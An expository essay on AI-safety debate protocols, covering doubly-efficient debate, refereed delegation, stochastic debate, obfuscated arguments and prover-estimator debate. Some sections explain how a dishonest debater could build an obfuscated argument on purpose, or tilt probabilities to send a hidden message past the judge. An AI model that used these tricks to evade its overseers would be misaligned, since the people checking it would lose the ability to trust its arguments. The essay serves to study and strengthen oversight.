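The honest player in the first theorem about debate may have to compute half of a run of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps. No real system can do that, so a developer can't use the theorem to predict what a real system would learn from playing. In a badly designed debate, honesty might win only for a player who can search through every possible solution to a problem, and everyone else would do better by lying. In 2023, Brown-Cohen and colleagues set out to design debates that an honest player with ordinary computing power can win. They called the result doubly-efficient debate because both the honest player and the judge do a feasible amount of work.

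Their definition requires the honest player to run in polynomial time. The judge's time may grow only in proportion to the length of the problem and the length, l, of a single question to a person. The number of such questions should ideally stay fixed however long the argument is. The dishonest player has unlimited time. If the honest player still wins under these terms, then refuting a lie is easier than lying, a claim that Irving and colleagues had left to be tested.

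An honest player with limited computing power can only debate a computation that it could carry out itself, so the number of steps, T, has to be feasible. This narrows the range of questions and rules out the prime-counting game, which involves 10³⁰ numbers.

### Pointing to a wrong step

Suppose the rules for approving a contract are to ask a lawyer whether each of its 1,000 clauses is fair, keep a running count of the fair ones, and approve the contract if the count reaches 990. The lawyer would find only 985 clauses fair, but Alice claims that the contract passes. The debate has three steps:

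1. Alice writes out the transcript, with the 1,000 answers she says the lawyer would give and the count after each one.
2. Bob names one entry that he says is wrong, along with the earlier entries it depends on.
3. The judge reads only those entries. If Bob disputed a count, the judge does the addition. If he disputed an answer, the judge puts that one question to the lawyer. Alice wins if the entry is right.

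To reach 990, Alice has to falsify at least five answers or one of the counts. Bob follows the same instructions, predicting the lawyer's answers as he goes, and stops at the first entry that differs from his own, since later entries may differ only because they build on it. If that entry is Alice's "fair" for clause 212, the lawyer reads clause 212, calls it unfair, and Alice loses. Checking the whole contract would take the lawyer about 167 hours at ten minutes a clause, while the debate takes ten minutes of the lawyer's time.

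As in the circuit debate, if Alice's verdict is false, some entry in her transcript doesn't follow from the ones before it, however much computing power she has. Bob finds that entry by running the instructions once. If her transcript is correct, Bob can't find an error even with unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that any computation of T steps has a debate like this, in which the honest player's work is at most a fixed multiple of T log T and the judge asks a human at most one question.

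They also give a halving version, which suits programs that need little memory. Bob has to rerun the disputed stretch in every round, but it halves each time, so he runs at most about 2T steps.

Alice may also have to find the solution before she can defend it. In one of the paper's examples, a researcher asks whether caffeine improves learning in college students, and Alice must propose a plan, justify it, and carry it out. The theorem doesn't cover the work of finding the plan. It guarantees only that the two sides can debate efficiently whether the plan and its execution meet the standard that careful human reviewers would apply. Alice loses if she proposes a bad plan, even if a good one exists.

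### When both sides can rerun the program

Cloud computing is a simpler setting because no step needs a person. A client with a weak computer wants a result from servers it doesn't trust. *Refereed delegation of computation* (Canetti, Riva and Rothblum, 2013) describes a protocol in which the client gives the job to several servers and gets the right answer as long as at least one is honest. A majority vote wouldn't guarantee this, since most of the servers might be dishonest.

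When two servers disagree, the client searches for the first point where their runs diverge, in a number of rounds that grows only with the logarithm of the program's length. At each point, the servers send hashes, which are short fingerprints of their memory, instead of its full contents. The protocol relies on nobody being able to find two different memories with the same hash. The client then checks the one step after the last hash on which both servers agree. Canetti and colleagues built a prototype called Quin for ordinary Windows programs, tested it on live cloud servers, and found it efficient enough for practical use.

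Some blockchains use the same search. A rollup is a system that processes transactions on outside computers and posts only the results to a blockchain, where computation is expensive. If someone disputes a result, the search narrows the dispute to one instruction, and a program on the blockchain acts as the referee by running that instruction. *Permissionless Refereed Tournaments*, the 2022 paper on disputes between programs, covers this setting and the extra work an honest party faces when many opponents challenge it at once.

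*Refereed Learning* (2025) extends the idea from running programs to judging models. A learner that can only query the models assesses their quality with the help of two competing provers, one of them honest. The provers may have more computing power than the learner, or know the right answers or the models themselves. Their help can make the learner's assessment much more accurate while using far fewer resources.

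Finding the first divergence works because a program always gives the same result on the same data. People don't, so two honest runs of the contract instructions might differ at clause 3 even if neither contains a mistake.

### When people give different answers

Brown-Cohen and colleagues model human judgement as a random process. If 75% of lawyers would call a clause fair, asking a randomly chosen lawyer gives the answer "fair" with probability 0.75. If Alice wrote down the answers herself, she could choose the convenient one every time. Each answer would be plausible on its own, like each toss in a run of 100 heads, so Bob could not show that any one of them was wrong.

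In their main protocol, Alice therefore states probabilities and has no control over the outcomes. Each entry in the transcript is a 0 or a 1, and each one goes through the same procedure:

1. Alice states the probability that the next entry is 1, given the earlier entries.
2. Alice asks a separate copy of Bob for a random number between 0 and 1, and Bob asks a separate copy of Alice for another. They add the two numbers and drop the whole part of the sum.
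3. The entry is 1 if the result is at most Alice's stated probability, and 0 if it is higher.
4. Bob either lets the debate continue or stops it because he thinks her probability is wrong.

If the copies supply 0.37 and 0.85, the sum is 1.22 and the result is 0.22. Had Alice stated 0.75, the entry would be 1. One honest copy is enough to make the draw fair, because adding any other number to a uniformly random one and dropping the whole part leaves it uniformly random. The copies have to be separate so that neither can see the other's number before choosing its own. With language models, a developer can create such a copy by running the same model again without the earlier messages. Using separate copies in this way is called cross-examination, and only the random version of the protocol needs it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also use the word for pointing to an error.

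If Bob never stops the debate, the last entry is the verdict. If he does, the judge puts the disputed question to many people and compares their answers with the probability Alice stated. In the caffeine example, the instructions exclude any study with a clear methodological flaw. Alice leaves out one study, stating that 75% of people would see such a flaw in it, and Bob stops the debate there. Alice wins if the share of raters who see the flaw is close enough to 75%. Otherwise, Bob wins.

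### Why small errors must stay small

The judge's estimate is approximate no matter how many people the judge asks, so the rules must allow Alice some margin of error. She could use that margin at every step. An error of one part in T is far too small for the judge to notice, but T such errors in the same direction could change the verdict.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues deal with this by requiring the computation to be K-Lipschitz. Write M for the instructions, x for the problem, O for the people who answer the questions, and O′ for any other group of people. P[M with O says yes to x] is the probability that the instructions end in "yes" when O answers. Then, for every problem x,

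|P[M with O says yes to x] − P[M with O′ says yes to x]| ≤ K × (the largest difference between O and O′ on any one question).

If K is 2 and no question's probability changes by more than one percentage point, the verdict's probability changes by at most two points.

The 2024 version of the paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues compares two ways of combining yes-or-no answers from a population. Small errors in the answers barely change the average, but a single changed answer can flip the XOR, which indicates whether the number of yeses is odd. With 1,000 people and a 0.1% chance of recording each answer wrongly, the expected average moves by at most 0.1 percentage points, but the XOR is correct only about 57% of the time. Brown-Cohen and colleagues argue that a computation this fragile is hardly worth running, since even real data on human answers would contain errors of that size.

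The protocol sets d = 150K. An honest Bob stops the debate when Alice's probability differs from his own estimate by at least 1/(2d), and the judge rules against her if it differs from the people's answers by at least 1/(4d). If Alice tells a large lie, Bob almost certainly notices it and the judge almost certainly confirms it. If she tells only small lies, her probabilities are exactly right for a slightly different group of people, whose answers differ from the real ones by less than 1/d on every question. The debate then follows the instructions correctly with that other group. Because the computation is K-Lipschitz, the probability of the verdict differs from the true one by less than K/d = 1/150.

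The theorem covers questions on which the instructions, carried out with real people, would give the right answer more than two thirds of the time. On these questions, an honest Alice wins with probability at least 3/5, and a dishonest Alice with probability at most 2/5. A player with a 60% chance of winning each debate wins the majority of 101 debates about 98% of the time.

The table gives the cost of each protocol, leaving out constant factors. S is the memory the computation needs.

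| Protocol | Honest player's work | Judge's work | Questions to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halving | T log T | S log T | 1 |
| Pointing to an error | T log T | l log T | 1 |
| Random answers | K² T log T | K² + l log T | K² |

### A constant of twenty million

The last column doesn't contain T, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues can say that a constant amount of human judgement is enough when K is fixed. Their protocol also states the constant. When Bob stops the debate, the judge collects 192 × d² × ln 100 answers to the disputed question. At K = 1, d is 150, and the number is

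192 × 150² × ln 100 ≈ 19.9 million.

At ten seconds per answer, that is about 28 working years. The judge needs so many answers because the margins are narrow. At K = 1, Alice loses if she is off by a sixth of a percentage point, so if she honestly says 75% in the caffeine example, the raters' share must fall between about 74.8% and 75.2%. By comparison, a typical opinion poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three points.

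Asking people every question in the argument takes at most T answers. At K = 1, the published protocol therefore saves human work only on arguments with more than about 20 million questions for people. However, it needs no human answers if Bob doesn't stop the debate.

The number of answers the judge needs also grows with the square of K, to about two billion at K = 10. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that the protocol saves work only if K grows more slowly than the square root of T. A majority vote doesn't meet this condition when opinion is close. For a vote over 1,000 questions that each divide people almost evenly, K is about 25, and the judge would need over 12 billion answers, when 1,000 would settle the vote directly. But if 90% of people would say yes to every question, K is a little over 2.

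The figure of 19.9 million answers is partly due to a loose bound in the proof. With Hoeffding's inequality, a sharper standard bound on sampling error, the same argument needs about 59,000 answers when K = 1 and d = 20. An honest Alice then wins at least 59% of the time and a dishonest one at most about 44%. The number can't fall to just a few, because halving the margin of error takes four times as many answers.

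The debaters also have to do a lot of computation. In an argument of a million steps, an honest player at K = 1 simulates about 80 million human answers for each step. These simulations take no human time, but they have to match what people would say to within a fraction of a percentage point. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that this may assume too much of AI systems, and they leave open whether the theorem still holds when the debaters can predict human answers only roughly.

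The logic of the proof is less in doubt, because Lean has checked it. *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, the code that accompanies the paper, proves the protocol correct with different constants, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues advise readers to trust those over the ones in the paper. The code takes its random numbers from an outside source and counts only questions to the oracle as work. Irving (2023), in *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result*, called the theorem fairly simple and the paper "just a baby step". Lean can't confirm the assumption that real people answer like independent coin tosses with fixed odds.

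### What Alice can do with the margin

Because of the Lipschitz condition, Alice can't use the margin to change the verdict by much. According to *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026), she can still use it to send a hidden message. In the paper's example, the debate is about whether a bridge is unsafe, and Alice also wants to signal that neglected maintenance caused the damage. She raises all her probabilities slightly to send that message and lowers them slightly to send the opposite one. Each probability is close enough to the truth to pass, but together they shift the pattern of 0s and 1s in the transcript, and anyone who knows what to look for can read the message from that shift.

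Holland and colleagues prove that a tilt smaller than 1/(16d) hardly affects Alice's chance of winning, while the information she conveys grows in proportion to the number of steps and to the square of the tilt. At K = 1, that limit is about 0.04 percentage points. With a tilt that small, the number of steps times the squared tilt reaches 1 after around six million steps. At that scale, according to the theorem, she should have conveyed a substantial part of the message. Short debates therefore leak little through tilts of this size, but the protocol is meant for very long ones.

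One proposed rule lets Bob also object to a steady drift over the last W steps. Honest sampling errors tend to cancel out over many steps but a constant tilt doesn't, so a longer window reveals a smaller tilt. A window of 256 steps is enough to detect a tilt of 1/(16d). Under this rule, an honest Alice defending a true claim still wins at least 3/5 of the time, and an Alice who keeps up a detectable tilt wins at most one time in 150. The judge has to do more work because the check needs people's answers for every step in the window. The rule targets only this kind of signal, and Alice could still send others through her choice of evidence or the order in which she presents it.

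### The argument has to be written out in full

All of these protocols require Alice to produce every step of the argument in a form that a person could judge. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this a key requirement and a limitation. The follow-up post *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains why this requirement may be impossible to meet in practice. During training, an AI system may have learned to answer questions quickly by using patterns across a huge amount of data. The system can check its own steps, but a person can't, and a version that people could follow might be as long as the whole training dataset.

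A human-checkable version of the AI's argument should exist in principle. According to the extended Church–Turing thesis, a simple standard model of a computer can simulate any computation with at most a polynomial slowdown. Human judgement and the AI's reasoning are both computations, so translating one into the other should multiply the number of steps only polynomially. In theory, the debate would still count as efficient, but a polynomial increase can be enormous. The post's example is a hundredth power. Even with a fifth power, an argument of 1,000 AI steps would become 10¹⁵ human-checkable steps, and Alice would need about 32,000 years to write them at 1,000 steps a second.

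The post models the gap with two oracles, H for human judgement and D for the AI's. Both answer "yes", "no" or "don't know", and D can answer every question that H can, plus some that H can't. Suppose Alice's argument consists of t questions to D, and a person could follow each of D's answers if Alice expanded it into t smaller steps. A version that a person could check in full then has t² steps, or a million when t is 1,000.

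Alice can avoid most of that work by expanding only the part that Bob disputes:

1. She writes the 1,000-step version that relies on D, and Bob names one step.
2. She expands that step into 1,000 human-checkable ones, and Bob names one of those.
3. The judge checks it, with at most one question to a person.

Alice has written 2,000 steps instead of a million. The difference grows with each added level. If each step expands into 1,000 steps at the next level, she writes 5,000 steps over five levels, while the full version would have 10¹⁵.

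This works only if Bob knows which step to dispute at every level. At the last level, he can predict what a person would say. Higher up, D may answer "don't know" to every question in Alice's argument, and then Bob can be certain that she has made an error but be unable to find it.

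## What if neither debater can find the faulty step?

Irving and colleagues knew in 2018 that the best strategy in a debate might take more computing power than any real system has. Whether this would matter in ordinary arguments became clearer in the second half of 2019, when a team at OpenAI ran debates with human experts standing in for powerful AI systems. *Writeup* (2020), by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes the setup. Two people who understood physics debated a question in front of a judge who didn't. One defended the right answer honestly, and the other defended a clearly worse answer as cunningly as possible. The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes.

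Most of the questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need careful thought but little calculation. One is about what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. The level stays the same, because floating ice displaces its own weight of water. The team chose questions that its debaters understood well but that still confused attentive judges.

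In the early debates, the two sides took turns writing up to 350 characters of free text, and crowd workers judged the results. The workers rushed, so the team switched to smart, motivated judges who spent about an hour on a debate. The debates still didn't work reliably. Over the following year the researchers changed the rules each time they found a trick that worked:

| What the dishonest debater did | New rule |
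|---|---|
| Dodged questions and steered the judge away from the weak part of the argument | Each debater states separate claims, the other objects to some of them, and the debate moves to one disputed claim |
| Made claims that were each true but together suggested a false answer | Debaters may also dispute whether the claims support the answer |
| Changed the meaning of a vague term when challenged | Debaters may question a copy of the opponent that has not seen the later debate |
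| Sent the debate back to the same question again and again | Choosing where the debate goes next costs a debater a little of the score |
| Overstated how certain a claim was | The score rewards accurate probabilities, not only wins |

The last rule deals with a flaw in simple win-or-lose scoring. If a claim has a 98% chance of being true and the dishonest debater overconfidently says 99.99%, that debater will look better in the 98 cases out of 100 where the claim is true.

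Barnes explained the payment rule in April 2021 to Daniel Filan, host of the AI safety podcast AXRP. A debater who knows where the opponent's error is can pay in every round, because exposing the error at the end wins the debate and recovers the payments. A debater who attacks a sound argument also pays in every round but never finds an error. The rule therefore assumes that the honest debater knows where the error is.

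### An argument that Barnes could not refute

In one debate Barnes played both sides. The question was about water squirting from two pipes. She believed that without friction the water must squirt equally far from both, since otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. She could nevertheless make this case for the wrong answer, as Alice:

1. Where water flows faster, its pressure is lower. (This is Bernoulli's principle, which holds if the water loses no energy and stays at the same height.)
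2. Higher pressure makes water squirt farther.
3. By Bernoulli's principle, the pressure is higher in one pipe than in the other.
4. So the water from that pipe squirts farther.

Playing Bob, she was fairly sure the conclusion was wrong but couldn't say which step to dispute. The faulty step is probably step 2, because the water at lower pressure is already moving faster, and without friction the two effects cancel out. That is easy to say with the rest of the physics laid out, but she had to pick a step during the debate.

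She could have told the judge about the perpetual motion machine, which is a shorter and better argument. But then the judge would have had to weigh one whole argument against another, which a judge who doesn't know the subject can't do reliably. Narrowing a debate is meant to avoid such comparisons.

Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update* (2020), reported a year later that dishonest debaters could often produce arguments of this kind, and that no change to the rules had fixed the problem. They called these obfuscated arguments. In the situation they describe:

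- both debaters know that Alice's conclusion is false;
- a small number of faulty steps make the argument invalid;
- the argument is too large for a simple search to be likely to find one of them;
- neither debater knows where the faulty steps are, so the most Bob can honestly say is that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

Alice only has to split a question that she and Bob can both answer into smaller questions that neither can answer. She doesn't need to know more than Bob or be cleverer. Training both from the same network makes them equally strong, but that doesn't help because she can't find the error either.

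### A number that is not prime

The clearest example comes from arithmetic, where a computer can show that a number has factors without finding any. If a number p is prime and larger than 2, then dividing 2 to the power p − 1 by p always leaves a remainder of 1. For 91, the remainder of 2⁹⁰ is 64. So 91 is not prime, and the calculation, which takes fewer than a dozen multiplications, doesn't involve either of its factors, 7 and 13. (Some composite numbers pass this test, so computers use a stricter version called the Miller–Rabin test.)

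Suppose Alice claims that 91 is prime. Any number that is not prime has a factor between 2 and its square root, which for 91 is about 9.5, so she needs to claim only that none of the numbers from 2 to 9 divides 91. She splits this into two claims, one about 2 to 5 and one about 6 to 9. Bob knows from the test that one of them must be false, but he can't tell which from the remainder of 64. If he chose at random in each of three rounds, he would reach 7 one time in eight.

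Bob can find a factor of 91 by trying the divisions. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number made by multiplying two secret primes, and its square root is about 10³⁰⁸, so there are far too many divisions to try. Both debaters can run the fast test and learn that a factor exists. But if Bob could reliably choose the right half, about 1,024 choices would lead him to the factor. That would be a fast way of factoring, and nobody knows one for ordinary computers. The security of the widely used RSA encryption system depends on factoring being hard.

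Barnes and Christiano use RSA-2048 too, but their Alice picks a number X and claims that there is no prime factor below X and none above it. Bob then knows which claim to dispute first. A product of two different primes has one factor below its square root and one above it, so if X is at or below the square root, the claim about larger factors must be false, and if X is above it, the claim about smaller factors must be false. He starts guessing only later. If the argument covers only factors up to the square root, he doesn't have this clue.

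In their work on prover-estimator debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe the same trick with any number of intervals. Alice divides the range into q intervals and claims that none of them contains a factor. When Bob picks one, she divides it into q smaller intervals and makes the same claim about each.

Barnes and Christiano don't expect this example to defeat a real debate. An honest Alice who says that RSA-2048 is composite can support her claim with the test and a proof that the test works. The proof is short enough for Bob to search, and she may be able to convince the judge of this. If he finds no mistake in it, there probably isn't one. But his failure to find a factor of a 617-digit number isn't evidence of whether one exists. The judge can tell the two arguments apart because they look different, and Barnes and Christiano worried about cases where they look the same.

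### The odds for a Bob who guesses

If one of q sub-claims is false and Bob has no idea which, he picks it with probability 1/q. If the same thing happens in each of d rounds, he reaches the faulty step with probability

(1/q) × (1/q) × … × (1/q) = 1/qᵈ.

With ten halvings, the chance of reaching the faulty step is 1/2¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024, so on average Alice wins 1,023 of every 1,024 debates with a false claim. Splitting the same argument into different numbers of rounds and sub-claims doesn't help, because qᵈ is the number of steps in the argument. Two rounds with 32 sub-claims each also give 1 in 1,024. With twenty halvings, the chance is about one in a million.

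If Bob can't locate the error, his choices are no more informative than picking a step at random, so a correct final step barely reduces the judge's doubt. Repeating the debate doesn't help much either. It would take about 710 debates over the same 1,024-step argument to have an even chance of catching Alice once, and in that time the judge could read nearly the whole argument. A vague sense of where the error lies doesn't help much, because if Bob picks the right half 70% of the time in each round, he reaches the error in only about 3% of ten-round debates.

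Bob's odds improve if the argument contains many errors, but they can still be poor. Barnes and colleagues work through a case in which Alice overstates a count by k and spreads the excess evenly over the two halves at each split. Each halving discards about half of the errors, so if there are many more rounds than log₂ k, Bob will probably reach the end without finding one. A million-step argument with 1,000 errors takes twenty rounds, but the errors run out after about ten, so Bob has roughly one chance in a thousand of finding one.

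Some conclusions, however, are false only if a large share of the steps are wrong. Suppose a conclusion rests on 1,000 studies and stays true unless at least 300 of them are flawed. If it is false, Bob has at least a 30% chance of finding a flawed study by picking one at random, and ten independent debates would find one about 97% of the time. Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can safely trust an argument if it is small enough for a random search to find a single flaw, or robust enough to be wrong only if it has many flaws.

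### How to build one on purpose

Factoring is a special case, but Barnes and Christiano also give a method that works for any false claim F in formal logic. Alice picks a statement A that both debaters think has a 50% chance of being true. She then claims that A is true and that A implies F. If A is true, the second claim is false because F is false. If A is false, the first claim is false, but the second is true because a false statement implies everything. So exactly one of the claims is false, and Bob can't tell which unless he can work out whether A is true.

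She defends each claim in the same way with a fresh 50–50 statement, B for the first and C for the second. This gives four claims, and the single false one depends on how the coin-flip statements turn out:

| A | The other statement | The one false claim |
|---|---|---|
| False | B is true | B implies A |
| False | B is false | (B implies A) implies A |
| True | C is true | C implies (A implies F) |
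| True | C is false | (C implies (A implies F)) implies (A implies F) |

Each row has a probability of one quarter. After ten levels there are 1,024 claims, each with the same small chance of being the false one. Alice has to do little more than find statements that nobody can settle.

A judge would notice if a dishonest debater defended a claim about icebergs with statements about the digits of some huge number that were 50% likely to be true, so in ordinary language she needs sub-claims that sound like what an honest debater would say. Barnes and Christiano suggest picking one that is probably true if her answer is right, about 50% likely if her answer is wrong, and substantial enough to support the answer. She argues that it is true and that it implies her answer, then defends each of those two claims the same way. Eventually, either she is defending something that happens to be true,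 or she has gathered enough false but plausible assumptions to prove whatever she likes.

The researchers say they could do this for every physics question they were studying. They wrote out trees of claims for puzzles about an iceberg, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. In each tree, they saw no easy way to find the flaw without going through every claim. At the early splits, nobody could tell which half contained the mistake.

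### Why not make Alice prove that Bob would have found it?

If Alice lost whenever Bob said he knew there was an error but couldn't find it, a dishonest Bob could beat a sound argument. The rule works against all the arguments described so far, but the judge can't tell whether Bob is honest. Bob risks nothing by making the claim, and it becomes more believable as the argument gets longer.

| Rule | Alice's long argument is sound | Alice's long argument is obfuscated |
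|---|---|---|
| Alice wins unless Bob points to an error | Alice wins, correctly | Alice almost always wins, wrongly |
| Alice loses if Bob insists there is an error somewhere | Alice loses, wrongly | Alice loses, correctly |

The first rule gives completeness without soundness, and the second gives soundness without completeness. To get both, the judge would have to tell a sound argument from an obfuscated one. Both arguments are long and complicated, and in both cases Alice says that every step is almost certainly right, while Bob says that at least one is wrong. A step the judge checks is always correct in the sound argument and correct 1,023 times out of 1,024 in the obfuscated one.

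Human error makes even that difference harder to detect. If a judge wrongly rejects one correct step in a hundred, Alice loses 1% of her debates when her argument is sound and about 1.1% when it is an obfuscated argument of 1,024 steps. Training an AI system on those results would barely favor the sound argument.

Asking the debaters for probabilities runs into the same limit. Barnes and Christiano also wrote out honest argument trees for two of their physics questions. Each tree had about 30 claims when it was less than half filled in. The largest disagreement over any final claim they reached was between probabilities of about 100% and 96%. The judge often had to be at least 99% sure to side with the honest debater, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to ask.

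Paying to choose where the debate goes leaves an honest Bob worse off if he can't find the error, because he pays in every round and gains nothing.

An honest Alice might try to convince the judge that Bob would have found an error if there were one, as she does with the primality proof. Barnes and Christiano give three reasons why she may fail with other arguments. The claim may be false, she may not know whether it is true, or she may know it only through experience that she can't put into words. For example, a physicist might say that approaching a problem through energy usually gives cleaner arguments than adding up forces. She has seen this happen in hundreds of problems she has solved, but the judge has solved none.

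### Replies to the problem

Under the December 2020 post, a commenter suggested holding a second debate about whether an argument has this suspicious character. Someone apparently from the research team agreed that this was the obvious next step. But an expert may have good reason to be suspicious and still be unable to justify the suspicion in a debate, because it comes from patterns seen in many examples. Alice only needs the argument not to look suspicious to the judge.

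Another commenter proposed that both debaters write out their whole arguments before the debate, in language the judge can follow, and then quote from each other's text. This works only for arguments short enough to write down. For debaters limited to polynomial time, it reduces the range of questions from PSPACE to the class MA, in which a judge who can toss coins checks a complete written proof of polynomial length. The doubly-efficient protocols of 2023 have a similar limit, because their debaters have to write out every step. Barnes and Christiano add that if a proof is short enough to write out, a checker could read all of it. They suggest using a model trained to imitate a human as the checker, which would save human time.

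*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* later proposed letting Bob test whether Alice can answer the kind of question her argument depends on. In the factoring example, Bob multiplies two primes he chose and asks a fresh copy of Alice whether the product has a factor in a certain interval. He knows the answer, so if she wrongly says there is none, he can prove it. This refutes her claim to know such things without Bob having to factor her number.

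This only works if Bob can make up questions that look exactly like hers and whose answers he knows. This is easy for factoring, because multiplying is fast. But finding even one question together with its solution is too hard for some puzzles based on cryptographic hash functions, which scramble data in a way that nobody can feasibly reverse. Another objection, from a commenter on that post, is that the fresh copy of Alice could say she doesn't know, which proves nothing about the original question unless the two are equally hard. Someone conceded in reply that nobody had found a plausible way to state that condition formally.

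Barnes and Christiano looked outside debate for what they thought was missing. They argue that much of what a trained model knows comes from patterns in data rather than step-by-step reasoning, and that no short argument can justify it. Christiano's proposal, imitative generalisation, is meant to cover that kind of knowledge. Barnes gave Filan the example of a set of training photographs in which every husky stands on snow, so an ordinary model may learn that snow means husky. Under the proposal, the trainers search for a written guide that helps people who know nothing about breeds label the photographs correctly. They also ask those people how plausible the guide seems before seeing any data. People would find a rule about pointed ears and thick fur more plausible than one about snow, so the trainers would choose the guide that uses ears and fur. For most knowledge, such a guide would be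 far too long for anyone to read, and Barnes said in 2021 that the researchers had no version that seemed likely to work in practice.

### How common are such arguments?

The 2020 evidence is more limited than some later accounts suggest. Barnes and Christiano wrote that a dishonest debater "can often create" arguments of this kind. When a commenter asked whether the team had shown the arguments to other experts to see if they could find the flaw, the team said it had not done so systematically. In 2021, Barnes told Filan that the team had written a number of these arguments, looked them over and judged that someone with practice could get good at producing them. She said they had not "robustly experimentally shown" this, and that other people should not necessarily be convinced. She was still pessimistic, and thought the problem made debate much weaker than the team had hoped.

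Brown-Cohen and colleagues nevertheless write that obfuscation "emerged naturally" in the 2020 work, and they take this as a sign that it is likely in some settings. The experiments partly support the claim that it emerged naturally, since Barnes ran into the Bernoulli argument while playing an ordinary debate. But people built the larger trees deliberately, in one subject, and nobody counted how often a fresh opponent failed to find the flaw. AI systems trained to win might be much better than people at constructing such arguments, as the team noted in its reply to the question about other experts.

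One commenter in 2024 doubted that obfuscated arguments work in general. Such an argument has to spread the chance of an error thinly over many steps, which happens to be easy with factors but may be hard in many subjects. If researchers could identify where it is hard, debate would be safe there. The commenter also suspected that a false claim might soon contradict itself even in cases that look bad for debate.

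A reply distinguished weak cases from strong ones. Weak cases are common. If someone asks for the best holiday destination, for example, Alice can give the best answer she has found so far, knowing that more searching might turn up a better one. Bob can usually beat her by searching longer, so the remedy is to give him more computing power and see whether the verdict changes. The primality example is a strong case. A little extra computing finds nothing, not even near misses to guide Bob, and he would need a huge increase to find the factor. The open question is whether problems need such a huge increase only when they have some special structure that a protocol could exploit.

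Barnes and Christiano are more pessimistic because experts are rightly 90% confident in an answer far more often than they can write down, in reasonable time, an argument for it that a layperson could check step by step. An expert who tries has to replace her own concepts with simpler ones, which makes the argument long and unfamiliar even to her, so she may not be able to find an error in it either. A subject could therefore contain many true answers that AI systems know but cannot defend in this kind of debate. In those subjects Bob would need some way to win without finding the error, and prover-estimator debate gives him one by letting him assign probabilities to the sub-claims.

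### The same trouble without an opponent

Iterated distillation and amplification is a proposal related to debate, but it has no debaters. A person splits a hard question into sub-questions and passes them to copies of an AI model. For a question about where to go on holiday, one copy might look up flight prices, another the climate and a third the travel rules. The trainers then teach a new model to imitate the person and the copies working together, and the person uses copies of that model to answer harder questions. After several rounds, one model imitates a large tree of people and helpers, each doing a small job.

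The equivalent of an obfuscated argument is a split that includes questions the model can't answer. Suppose a person wants to know whether RSA-2048 is prime and gives each of 1,024 copies a range of numbers to search for factors. Each copy searches a little of its range, finds nothing and reports that the range contains no factors. All but one of these reports are true, but together they lead to the false conclusion that the number is prime. The person would have gotten the right answer by asking one copy to run a fast primality test.

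In this example, a poor choice of sub-questions is enough to teach the new model to give the wrong answer directly, even though nobody lied or tried to win. The researchers noted under the 2020 post that trainers can't always tell whether a tree used a good or bad split without unpacking the whole tree. Amplification, like debate, was supposed to make that unpacking unnecessary.

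## Can Bob win by saying how likely each step is to be wrong?

Suppose a programmer submits a change that puts all the logic into one giant function. The reviewer is fairly sure that it contains bugs but can't point to one, and the programmer probably can't either. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) uses this example to explain a protocol in which Bob only has to state how likely each part of Alice's argument is to be right, instead of finding the faulty step. Alice then has to name a part where his number is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. If neither of them can locate the flaw, she can't reliably do that, and she earns almost nothing.

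Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras published the full paper in June 2025. Its main theorem contained an error that came from the definition of stability, the condition that an honest Alice's arguments have to meet. Chen, Li and Xun found and fixed the error and are now co-authors of the corrected version, dated 23 July 2026. Blog posts and comments from 2025, including the original authors' summary, describe the old definition.

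### One round of the protocol

Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob states the probability that the right answer is yes. A trusted random source then draws a yes or a no with that probability, and Alice gets a small bonus if the draw matches her answer. Each round after that goes as follows:

1. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too low, too high or about right.
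2. She splits the claim into q sub-claims, whose answers an agreed rule combines into an answer for the claim.
3. Bob goes through the sub-claims in order and gives a probability for each. The random source draws an answer each time, and Bob's next probability may depend on the answers so far.
4. The rule combines the drawn answers into an outcome for the claim, and Alice is paid according to how far it lies from Bob's earlier probability in the direction she predicted.
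5. Alice picks a sub-claim, which becomes the next claim to debate, along with the probability Bob gave it.

The payment in step 4 is

stake × direction × (outcome − Bob's earlier probability),

where the outcome is 1 for yes and 0 for no, and the direction is +1 for "too low", −1 for "too high" and 0 for "about right". Whatever Alice gains, Bob loses. If Bob said 60% and Alice called that too low, she gains 0.4 of the stake when the outcome is yes and loses 0.6 of it when the outcome is no. If Bob's numbers for the sub-claims really do produce a yes 60% of the time, these gains and losses cancel out on average. She makes a profit only when he contradicts himself and she guesses which way.

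After d splits, the sub-claim is small enough for a person to judge. Before the judge answers, a copy of Alice that has not seen the debate writes out the passage in question. This form of cross-examination prevents Alice from changing the text of her argument to suit the question that has come up. The judge's answer then replaces the drawn outcome in the same formula.

Alice now chooses where the debate goes, which was Bob's job in the earlier protocols.

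### One hidden flaw among ten sub-claims

In the factoring example, Alice claims that a product of two secret primes is prime. Suppose she splits the range up to the product's square root into ten intervals and claims, for each one, that it contains no factor. Bob knows that exactly one of the ten claims is false but not which, so in the original debate he would lose nine times out of ten.

Here, Bob says that the probability of the number being prime is 0. He then gives each of the ten claims a probability of 90%, in such a way that exactly one of them always comes out false. The outcome for the whole claim is therefore always no, as he predicted, and Alice earns nothing from the round. Suppose that the judge can check a single interval. Alice picks one and says that Bob's 90% is too low. Nine times out of ten the interval has no factor and she gains 0.1. The tenth time it has one, and she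 loses 0.9:

0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

Saying "too high" gives the same average. If Alice splits the interval into ten smaller ones, Bob gives each a 1% chance of containing the factor. In general, if q sub-claims hide one flaw, his estimate for a true sub-claim is off by 1/q after one split and by 1/q² after two. Alice is paid in proportion to his error, so the deeper she tries to hide the flaw, the less she can win.

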